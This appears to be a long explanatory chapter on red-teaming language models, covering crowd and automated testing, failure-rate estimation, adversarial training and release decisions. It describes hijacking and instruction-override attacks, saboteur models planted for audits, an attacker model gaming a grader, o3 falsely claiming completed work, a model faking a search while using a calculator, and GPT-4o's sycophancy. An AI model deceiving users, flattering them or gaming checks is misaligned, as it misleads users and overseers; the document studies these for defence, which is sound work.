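Suppose testers find 200 validated failures, which the organisers sort into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds appear only once and the other 18 appear more than once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

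To see why this works, imagine that one of the 200 failures had been found last. It would have been a new kind of failure only if no other failure in the collection was of the same kind. That is true of 12 of the 200, so 6% is a sensible guess for the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

This chance is per failure, not per attempt. If 3.2% of attempts succeed, as in the hijacking contest, about one attempt in 520 (0.19%) will reveal a new kind of failure.

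Software engineers use the estimate in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to see what breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats this like a biologist's search for new species, counting each path an input takes through the code as a species. Twelve hours into one example, the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. The engineer could decide whether that was low enough to stop. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimate to searches that have found no security flaws. An input that exposes the first flaw must do something new, so the chance of seeing a flaw can be no higher than the chance of seeing anything new.

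In fuzzing, a program can record exactly which path an input took, but with language models someone has to decide what counts as a kind of failure, and the estimate depends heavily on that decision. If the organisers sort the same 200 failures into five broad kinds, each with many examples, the estimate is zero. If they sort them so finely that 120 failures are each the only one of their kind, it is 60%. If they treat every different text as its own kind, as the contest's duplicate check did, each kind appears once and the estimate is always 100%. Organisers should settle on their categories before they calculate anything, ideally so that one repair would fix every failure in a category.

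The estimate can also mislead when the sample is small. If testers have found ten failures, two each of five kinds, the estimate is zero, but the search is probably far from finished. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which is about when to stop rerunning a program that sorts data into clusters, warns that a rule based only on this estimate can stop too soon for this reason.

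The estimate also assumes that findings keep coming from the same source in the same way. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that build on their own discoveries. The chance of finding a particular error rises during such a search, which distorts the estimate. The paper calls this "adaptive bias" and develops estimates that correct for it in fuzzing. People adapt in messier ways, by copying one another, getting bored or reading about a new technique overnight.

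Payment rules can distort the estimate in either direction. When pay per success leads testers to repeat one easy failure, the repeats raise the total and lower the estimate, so the search looks almost finished even though testers have only stopped exploring. When a rule that pays only the first finder discourages repeat reports, many kinds of failure appear only once and the estimate is too high.

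### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can't run three million trials for every behaviour she worries about, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a smaller test. One is to ask the same question many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 64%. A model that gives no harmful answers when sampled once per request can therefore still have a small chance of answering many of those requests harmfully.

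Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the same probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless changes of wording can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off when someone else phrases the same request differently.

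Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on such probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a bad answer one time in 1,000, or 10^−3, and the riskiest of 1,000 queries does so one time in 100, or 10^−2. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query |
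|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

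A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still much more useful to a developer than assuming zero. The more serious limitation for crowd tests is that Jones and colleagues assumed people would not adapt their questions to the model's answers. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasting for the billions of queries that a popular chatbot receives would mean extrapolating much further.

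Eshra and colleagues use a different method, which shows what a crowd test would need to yield a probability. They define a fixed procedure for generating random prompts, then search in stages for prompts that cause a problem, such as an absurdly long answer. At each stage they keep the worst prompts, record what fraction they kept, and generate more like them. If they keep the worst 10% three times in a row, and 20% of the final group causes the problem, the probability that a prompt from the original procedure causes it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 model responses for an estimate.

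Human testers also move towards inputs that work, but nobody knows how selective they have been, so the same calculation isn't possible. Even Eshra and colleagues' probabilities apply only to their own recipe. Those probabilities varied a lot when the recipe changed, and the researchers say they aren't estimates of how often customers will see the problem.

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is better suited than a crowd test to predicting failures in use, because it replays real conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* draws on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and tests how well a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicts those failures. The prompts came from real conversations that had gone wrong, so they resemble what a crowd test produces.

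The number of failures found on difficult prompts was a poor guide to how the failure rate changed in live use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts. In live use they fell from about 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, as replayed conversations had predicted. Among the 13 comparisons in which the live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven. The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, at 20 to 16, and three of the difficult prompts' misses were ties at zero, because those prompts never produced a failure involving extremism.

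Replay usually predicted the rate to within a factor of two to five. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which better engineering could reduce. Overall, though, replay was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

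Replay can also miss rare misbehaviour. With about 700,000 live conversations, the researchers calculated that they could reliably spot a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of them. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but they wanted at least ten examples of a behaviour, not one, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. A behaviour just under their limit could still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

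Outside researchers can try a less accurate version with public data. When the OpenAI team replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

### What to record

Most of these problems are impossible to fix afterwards if the organisers kept only the successes. The product manager who tested Challenge.AI couldn't tell whether the classifier was biased for exactly this reason. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their own paper because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A developer should keep:

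- every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the model's reply, the time and an anonymous code for the tester
- the exact model version, its settings and any filters
- how the tester came to work on that model and task, and how many tries they had
- which attempts testers submitted, and what the validators decided
- the kind of failure, for repeats as well as first sightings
- the judge's error rate for each model, from a sample of accepted and rejected attempts that people have checked by hand
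- the result of rerunning a sample of successes and failures several times

The reruns are worth doing because models don't always give the same answer. Many of the hijacking contest's successful attacks failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model. Some attempts that failed in the contest would presumably have worked on a second try.

If the developer wants to compare two models, she should also assign some testers to them at random, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts. This will give her a fair comparison. The other testers can try whatever they like, which makes them more likely to find something she didn't expect.

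### When to stop

Testers can decide when to stop by comparing the cost of finding another kind of failure with its value. This is a better rule than stopping at a deadline or a round number of failures, which are convenient but don't indicate what testers would find next. Suppose each attempt costs 50 cents, including validation. Early in a test, 5% of attempts might succeed and 20% of the successes might be of a new kind, so one attempt in 100 finds a new kind of failure, at a cost of $50. Later, at the 3.2% and 6% in the earlier examples, a new kind costs about $260. The developer should continue as long as learning about another kind of failure is worth that much to her, and for a dangerous model it might well be worth a hundred times more.

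Because the Good–Turing estimate is easily distorted, whoever runs the test shouldn't stop the first time it looks low. It should stay low over several batches of attempts, and separately for each language and type of task. The next step is to bring in new testers who haven't seen the earlier findings. If they mostly rediscover known failures, the search has probably covered what people with those skills can find. If they quickly find new kinds, the first group ran out of ideas while the model still had undiscovered weaknesses.

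The developer needs a separate sample of realistic requests to support a claim about how often the model fails in ordinary use, and she should fix the sample's size in advance. To claim with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, she needs 30,000 requests without a failure. If one fails, she can't keep adding requests until the result is favourable, because that would give false reassurance more often than the 95% confidence level implies. She could instead plan from the start for 47,000 requests and allow one failure. If a failure would be unacceptable even once in 100 million uses, she would need 300 million requests, which is more than any test before release will include.

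## Developers and automated testers compared with crowds

At 50 cents an attempt, finding one more kind of failure late in a crowd test can cost hundreds of dollars. It is cheaper for developers to test the model themselves or have another AI model write the attempts, thousands of them overnight if necessary. Paying outsiders makes sense only if they find failures that both of these methods miss.

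### How developers test their own models

Developers who test without a plan tend to type whatever comes to mind. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, one of the inventors of LIME, and three colleagues offered them a structure called CheckList. The developer lists the abilities a model needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- simple cases with an obvious answer, such as "The soup wasn't good", which is negative
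- changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another
- changes with a predictable effect, such as adding a complaint to a review, which shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive

CheckList's templates turn each test idea into many sentences. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

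In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), a developer supplies a few example tests and a language model writes similar ones. The software runs these on the model under test and shows the developer the likely failures first. She keeps the real failures, which guide the next batch of tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that people found bugs five to ten times as effectively with AdaTest as with earlier methods.

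Both tools work best on models that give short answers, which a program can easily mark. Many developers now build on a general chatbot and control it with written instructions, so they need tests that fit those instructions. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a way for developers to add to their test set as they refine the instructions. The method is meant partly for small companies and individuals who can't hire a separate team of testers.

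Large companies have started using AI agents to write tests. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that builds tests. Of these, 88% measured what they were supposed to, and someone still has to find the 12% that didn't. A second agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

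Developers can also recruit colleagues from elsewhere in the company. In Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety*, more than 100 employees spent several weeks trying to make the company's chat model misbehave. The software recorded every prompt and reply, because people in earlier exercises had disliked copying them into a spreadsheet. Testers reported their own successes, and a live leaderboard showed who had the most.

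The four prizes for the most successes went to an AI researcher and three people with security jobs. Two of the three prizes for the most interesting attack went to a communications lead and a policy manager. Seven winners are too few to prove anything, but a company that invites only its engineers may find many failures that are mostly of the kinds engineers think of.

Testers could also remain anonymous, and most of the unconventional attacks came from people who did. Employees may hold back when colleagues can see what they typed, which would be a reason to use outsiders. Salesforce gives no overall success rate, though, and nobody ran the same exercise with outsiders.

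### Automated red teaming as a loop

In automated red teaming, a program does the work of a tester by repeating four steps:

1. A language model writes an input intended to cause a particular failure.
2. The program runs that input on the target model.
3. A fixed check or another model scores the result.
4. The first model reads the result and revises its attempt.

The algorithms that look for confident errors mostly choose from existing examples, whereas this loop writes new ones and revises them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacking model that revised its attempts with one that made the same number of separate tries. The model that revised succeeded more often, especially when it had many tries.

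OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red specifically to test other models. It learned by playing against several target models that were training at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the targets earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. In early experiments with only one target, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers added more targets with different weaknesses.

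OpenAI used roughly as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Most of the training was on hijacking agents and overriding instructions. GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for harmful information.

Scoring errors can also distort the loop's results. In one practice task, the target had been told not to use certain symbols. An attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. A person would have seen at once that the target hadn't broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues note that attacking models often exploit ambiguous cases like this, so a count of failures found by automated testing needs the same validation as a crowd's count.

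### GPT-Red and the human contestants

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the hijacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% is probably the share of individual human attacks that worked, since Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates. It can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, at least by the contest's own count. Claude Opus 4.5 held out in the most scenarios, and someone still beat it in 35% of them, so people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least that share. A developer deciding whether to hire a crowd needs to know in how many scenarios at least one person could beat the model.

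The contestants and GPT-Red also differed in effort. GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and drew fewer attempts than the other models. The contestants, many of them beginners, divided their time among 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. GPT-Red had been trained at enormous expense, though on different scenarios, and could practise on GPT-5.1 before submitting an attack. The comparison in OpenAI's accounts doesn't control for time or cost.

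GPT-5.5, a general model with no special training for the task, roughly matched the human average with a single attempt and no chance to practise on the target. For well-defined tasks like these, a developer who pays for average human attempts is buying what a general model can already supply. Hiring people makes more sense when they are the best at the task or will try something different.

### Three other comparisons

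Three studies compare unaided people with programs, or with people helped by programs, on the same tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran a contest with over 500 participants and compared it with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 400 days of records from a practice website run by Dreadnode, the company whose software collected the OLMo reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) had students test a shopping chatbot with and without AI help.

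| Study | Tasks | Success rates | Equal time or cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 scenarios | Crowd together 100%, best individual 75%, search 69% | No |
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges, 1,674 users | By hand 47.6%, with automation 69.5% | No |
| Park and colleagues | Free choice of failures, 71 students | Without AI help 4.0%, with it 14.2% | Equal time, 12 minutes each |

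The crowd's 100% means that at least one person solved each scenario, while the search got one run of up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the crowd for the same reason that averaging individual attacks favoured GPT-Red. If each run of the search had an independent 69% chance of solving each scenario, three runs would solve 97% of them. The real figure would be lower if the same scenarios were hard every time. The search did fairly well against individuals. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search solved about two fewer than the best of them and more than the other two. Nasr and colleagues also point out that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

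The Dreadnode figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own method. Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The researchers also began by labelling any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so people who gave up quickly mostly lowered the success rate for manual attacks.

Automated sessions involved more attempts than manual ones, but it's unclear how many more. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and eight per manual one. The first figure can't be right, because 868 automated sessions at that average would exceed their total of 214,271 attempts. Their totals suggest an average closer to 70. People who succeeded by hand were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation, partly because people tend not to write programs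 for challenges they can solve quickly by hand.

The student experiment is the fairest of the three because every student worked both with and without automated help, and about half started with the help. One program suggested things to try, a second pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the report. Students sent 310 messages and counted 51 successes with the programs, compared with 248 messages and 11 successes without them.

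Some of that increase may have come from how students judged the replies. They decided for themselves what counted as a success, and with AI help they had a program pointing out failures. Even the messages students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had the help, compared with 4.4% when they didn't. The students may have learned from the suggestions or become more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the replies without knowing which condition they came from.

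Students tried an average of 3.3 strategies each with the suggestions and 2.5 without them. The suggestions didn't add variety across the group, because the unaided students had together already covered every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' lists. A developer with one tester would therefore gain more variety from the suggestions than a developer with 71.

### The case for automation

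The case for automation rests on volume, repeatability and secrecy. Volume is the easiest to confirm. A program can keep going after eight attempts, when a person might get bored, and some of the Dreadnode challenges were solved only by people who used programs.

A program can also make the same number of attempts on every version of a model, which a crowd can't do. This avoids many of the problems with comparing models in contests. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to rerun a successful attack after a repair, and a program can do that at any time. But Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of the same search, so a developer should plan several runs and report them all.

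Testing in-house also helps keep a model secret before release, because the developer doesn't have to share it with outsiders who might leak something. But the developer then has to protect any model used to attack it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that nobody else can use the skills it learned in training.

It is less clear whether programs find new kinds of failure. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in their search results. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, but people in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had used a strategy of the same name nearly 14,000 times.

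Better evidence comes from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. When researchers reran the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. GPT-Red's attacks had apparently covered most of what those contestants knew. However, other training may also have helped, and new contestants would adapt to the new model.

### The case for people

People may have knowledge that a program lacks, pursue goals that nobody assigned, judge harm better and be independent of the developer. The comparisons barely test the first two advantages, because the organisers usually chose the targets and goals in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people might find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

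The results from Singapore show that people who speak regional languages can find failures in those languages, but nobody gave an automated tester the same tasks. Modern models can write in many languages, so the harder part for an automated tester may be recognising failures that depend on local history or customs. Techzine reports that Anthropic's auditing agents had particular trouble with context-specific behaviour.

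The closest evidence on unexpected findings comes from penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compares a group that could use language models with a group that couldn't. The group with AI found 104 distinct flaws and the other group found 62. The unaided group found sixteen flaws that the group with AI missed, including ten rated high and one rated critical. The best individual score also came from someone working without AI.

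Two groups of people will find different flaws anyway, so those 16 don't prove that AI help made the first group overlook anything. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals found 49 flaws in total but no more than 13 each. Most of them found the same two, and the other flaws were widely scattered among them. Adding a tester can therefore help even if that person is no better than the others. Most of the AI agents in that study stopped early, some in under 20 minutes, while people kept submitting flaws throughout the time they had.

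People are better placed than programs to judge harm, but only if they make the judgment themselves. In the shopping experiment, students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. When the program flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the program 96% of the time. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports.

The students didn't accept everything the program flagged. It flagged failures in 275 of 310 replies, but they counted only 51 successes in causing failures. They may have overruled it often, or it may have flagged failures they weren't trying to cause. Either way, a developer who keeps a "human in the loop" can't assume that the person has formed their own opinion.

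None of the studies measures testers' independence from the developer. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, chose the contest to compare it with and published the results. An attacking model may also share blind spots with a target from the same family, a concern some of the practitioners raised with Park and colleagues. Outside testers don't have that problem, although nondisclosure agreements limit how much the public gains from their independence.

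### Dividing the work

A natural way to divide the work is for people to find a new kind of failure and programs to produce variants of it. Dustin Farley worked this way in the OLMo exercise. Mulla and colleagues recommend the same approach, but their own results don't show that it works best. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. People may have turned to a program after failing by hand, so the combined group may have faced harder challenges.

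In Park and colleagues' system, a program groups finished reports without supervision, other programs offer suggestions during testing, and people make the final decisions. Suggestions helped students who had run out of ideas, but six said the suggestions had narrowed their own thinking. It may work better for testers to start alone and ask for suggestions only when stuck, and to record their own verdict on a reply before seeing the program's.

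Anthropic has tried a similar partnership on whole models. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models is a small test. In another Anthropic study, agents worked best when a second model wrote varied prompts for them, but they often failed to draw the right conclusion from accurate evidence. This suggests that a person may be useful for interpreting what agents find.

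The order of testing also matters. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, internal teams set the first priorities and outsiders later refine or expand them. A developer who adds automation can run her own tests and an automated tester first, then pay outsiders only for kinds of failure that neither has found. This will make each outside discovery look more expensive. If the automated tester has already found three-quarters of the kinds a crowd would find, a price of $260 per new kind becomes $1,040. That may still be a low price for finding a failure that could hurt many people.

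Using programs to find all the easy failures could, over time, worsen the shortage of expert testers that Gray Swan describes, because beginners learn on those failures. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should leave people room to develop their skills and make real decisions.

A developer can measure what outsiders add to her own tests. She runs the automated search on a fixed version of the model and keeps the findings private. She then gives a crowd the same version and the same budget, including the cost of validation. Validators sort both sets of failures without knowing which set each failure came from. Dividing the crowd's cost by the number of serious kinds of failure that only the crowd found gives the cost of each additional kind, which none of these studies calculated.

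## Repairing the model and deciding on release

Finding a failure helps users only once the developer acts on it. She has to work out which pattern the failure belongs to, because a repair aimed at a single example rarely helps with the next. Then she chooses a repair, retests the model on fresh cases, and keeps the original case for testing later versions. Someone must also decide whether the repaired model is good enough to release.

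### Choosing a repair

The engineer who tried Challenge.AI suspected that his sentiment classifier struggled when a word like "although" or "but" reverses a sentence. If more examples had confirmed this, he would have had four options:

- He could add such sentences to the training data. This is slow and may change how the classifier handles other sentences, but it can also fix sentences that nobody has thought of yet.
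- He could add a filter that sends any sentence containing these words to a person. This is quick and leaves the classifier alone, but the filter catches only the words on its list.
- He could change the product, for example by showing no label when the classifier's top two answers are close.
- He could document the problem and release the classifier anyway. This costs almost nothing and helps only the customers who read the documentation.

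Large developers use the last option too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of threatening hate speech. It also did worse at putting the company's instructions ahead of a user's. OpenAI released the model and promised to fix both problems. The model's score on sexual exploitation dropped as well, but researchers read the replies and judged that they broke the rules only mildly.

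### Why retesting the reported examples proves little

Suppose the engineer retrains his classifier on 40 reported sentences and it now gets all 40 right. It may have learned how "although" affects a sentence's sentiment, or it may have just memorised the 40 sentences. It may also have learned to call any sentence containing "although" positive, and would then misclassify "Although the food was good, the waiter was rude". To find out, he needs to test it on new "although" sentences, some positive overall and some negative. He also needs to test it on ordinary sentences to check that the retraining hasn't broken anything else.

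Many reported examples will pass when rerun even if nobody has repaired the chatbot, because it doesn't always give the same answer. If 100 reported prompts each cause a failure 30% of the time, and the developer reruns each one once, about 70 will pass.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of retest matters. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each type of task and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted all the old human-written attacks from the hijacking contest, but its scores on the held-back material ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the held-back attacks were chosen for their strength, and grading errors can keep any model below 100%. But a developer who reran only the old attacks would have thought the problem was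 solved.

A repair to another GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking, had a similar result. Its predecessor, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it couldn't complete, such as questions about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about charts that weren't there | 87% | 9% |
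| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Unanswerable questions the model declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training tasks. The third uses questions that outside researchers collected, and the improvement there was much smaller. The measures differ, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the repair carried over, but they're a good reason to get some retest cases from people who weren't involved in the repair.

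The developer should keep the old cases as well, because a later update can bring an old failure back. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recommend testing each new model on the examples from every earlier round. Old cases become less useful for measuring progress as models improve. OpenAI's recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, so the company made a harder test from conversations that resemble real use.

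### Training on examples written to fool a model

The obvious way to use the failures that testers find is to add them to the training data, but this can make a model worse, as Ipeirotis's team found with their web page classifier. Later researchers tried to work out when it helps.

Dynabench is a website where people write examples that fool a model but that other people can still answer. It opened with four tasks, on which 33% to 44% of the examples were confirmed to fool the model. For the hate speech task, the organisers trained and paid a group of analysts, and retrained the model after each of four rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of tests. In the last three rounds, the analysts also wrote a slightly edited version of about half of their entries to reverse the correct answer, such as by making a hateful sentence harmless. A model trained on both versions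 is less likely to treat a particular word as proof of hate.

The hate speech project didn't compare these examples with the same amount of ordinary data. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports such a comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages. Some earned 15 cents extra for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote without a model to fool. The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

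Training on questions that had fooled a model usually helped with other questions of that kind. The model RoBERTa gained six to nine percentage points on three older collections of questions that people had written to fool models. The same training usually hurt performance on ordinary questions. BERT did significantly worse on nine of 12 outside collections than it did after training on ordinary questions, and the gap was more than ten points on six of them. It answered 23.5% of biomedical questions exactly right, compared with 35.1% after ordinary training.

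This is probably because the bonus changed what people asked. BERT seems to have been good at dates, so workers asked about them less. In one set of successful questions, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large set of ordinary questions. A model trained on the successful questions gets little practice with dates, which people often want to know.

Kaushik and colleagues also tried training on a random sample of everything the bonus-seeking workers had written, including the questions BERT got right. This raised the biomedical score from 23.5% to 30.3%, so a developer who keeps only the successful attacks discards useful training data. Adding the model's original training questions also helped, and narrowed the gap on biomedical questions from about 12 points to 7.

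In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds of a small task in which a model reads one of ten passages and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. One group of workers wrote sentences with no model. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Specialists in the field wrote about 1,000 separate test sentences without trying to fool a model.

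For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. They soon stopped helping, but the workers facing a changing model had to keep thinking of new things to try. After 20 rounds, the model trained on these workers' sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It got about 84% of the test right, compared with 93% for people. The workers' sentences cost about twice as much each, and the benefit was limited to the ten passages. On two outside collections, none of the three methods produced a model noticeably better than the starting model.

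A developer with a single batch of failures should mix them with plenty of ordinary examples, as Kiela and colleagues advise. If she trains on a few hundred successful attacks alone, she may well end up with a worse product. Failures are most useful when she can retrain the model and send it back to the testers many times, and when the test covers the same subjects her customers will ask about.

### Newer results with chatbots

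The models in those experiments picked a label or copied out a phrase. A chatbot can also learn to refuse harmless requests. Suppose it gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, and a repair prevents all of those answers but makes it refuse one harmless request in 1,000. The chatbot will then refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful answer it avoids. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers give advice on making weapons, but not if they are only mildly rude.

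In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the highest-priority instructions when instructions conflict, for example by keeping a password secret when a user asks for it. An attacking model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them as GPT-5-Mini improved. GPT-5-Mini could have scored well by refusing whenever it saw a password, so the researchers added requests that looked forbidden but weren't, and counted refusing them as a failure. They also mixed in ordinary tasks such as writing.

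| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to human testers who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour when the model had written safety rules | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Score on advanced science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Score on competition maths | 93% | 94% |
| Chat comparisons won against an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for a style that users prefer | 0.46 | 0.40 |

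These results are much better than those from 2021. Failures against human testers fell by about two-thirds, and the model was as good at maths and science as before. The last two rows show real losses, although Guo and colleagues describe them as slight. On their own test for needless refusals, the model improved from 79% to 100%, but on one adapted from an outside dataset it went from 91% to 90%, so the improvement was mainly on the kind of task it had been trained on.

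Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained against attacks still fail on simple variations of requests. They attribute these failures to training sets that cover too little of what people might type, and got better results by having another model generate a wider range of likely prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

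A developer choosing between the two versions of GPT-5-Mini by user preference would have kept the less safe one. OpenAI relied on much the same evidence in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered people.

The update combined several changes, including some to memory and to how the model learned from users. Each had looked like an improvement by itself. One rewarded the model in training for getting a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

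The update had done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets and in its limited trial, although some of the company's in-house expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the expert testers didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

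A few testers had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good numbers, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because of the "positive signals" from users in the trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model to get. A model that flatters people will do well in both the training and the trial.

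Users then exposed what the tests had missed. Many were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI admits had not been a primary focus. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the model could encourage many bad decisions within a few days.

As a quick repair, the company edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday. It then went back to the old version, which took about a day. For GPT-5, released that August, it made a more thorough repair by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. The GPT-5 system card explains that changing the prompt is easier than retraining but has less effect.

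On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The trials are better evidence because the messages were new. Both comparisons use the GPT-4o model in service at the time, not the update that OpenAI withdrew. If the company used the same scoring method in training and testing, the model may also have learned to avoid the flattery that method detects while still flattering people in other ways.

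Fixing how ChatGPT responded to people in distress took longer. Reddit users had been describing severe mental health crises since the spring of 2025. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. It also created new test sets alongside the update.

### Who can stop a release

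The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and trial results over its testers. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and give direct feedback.

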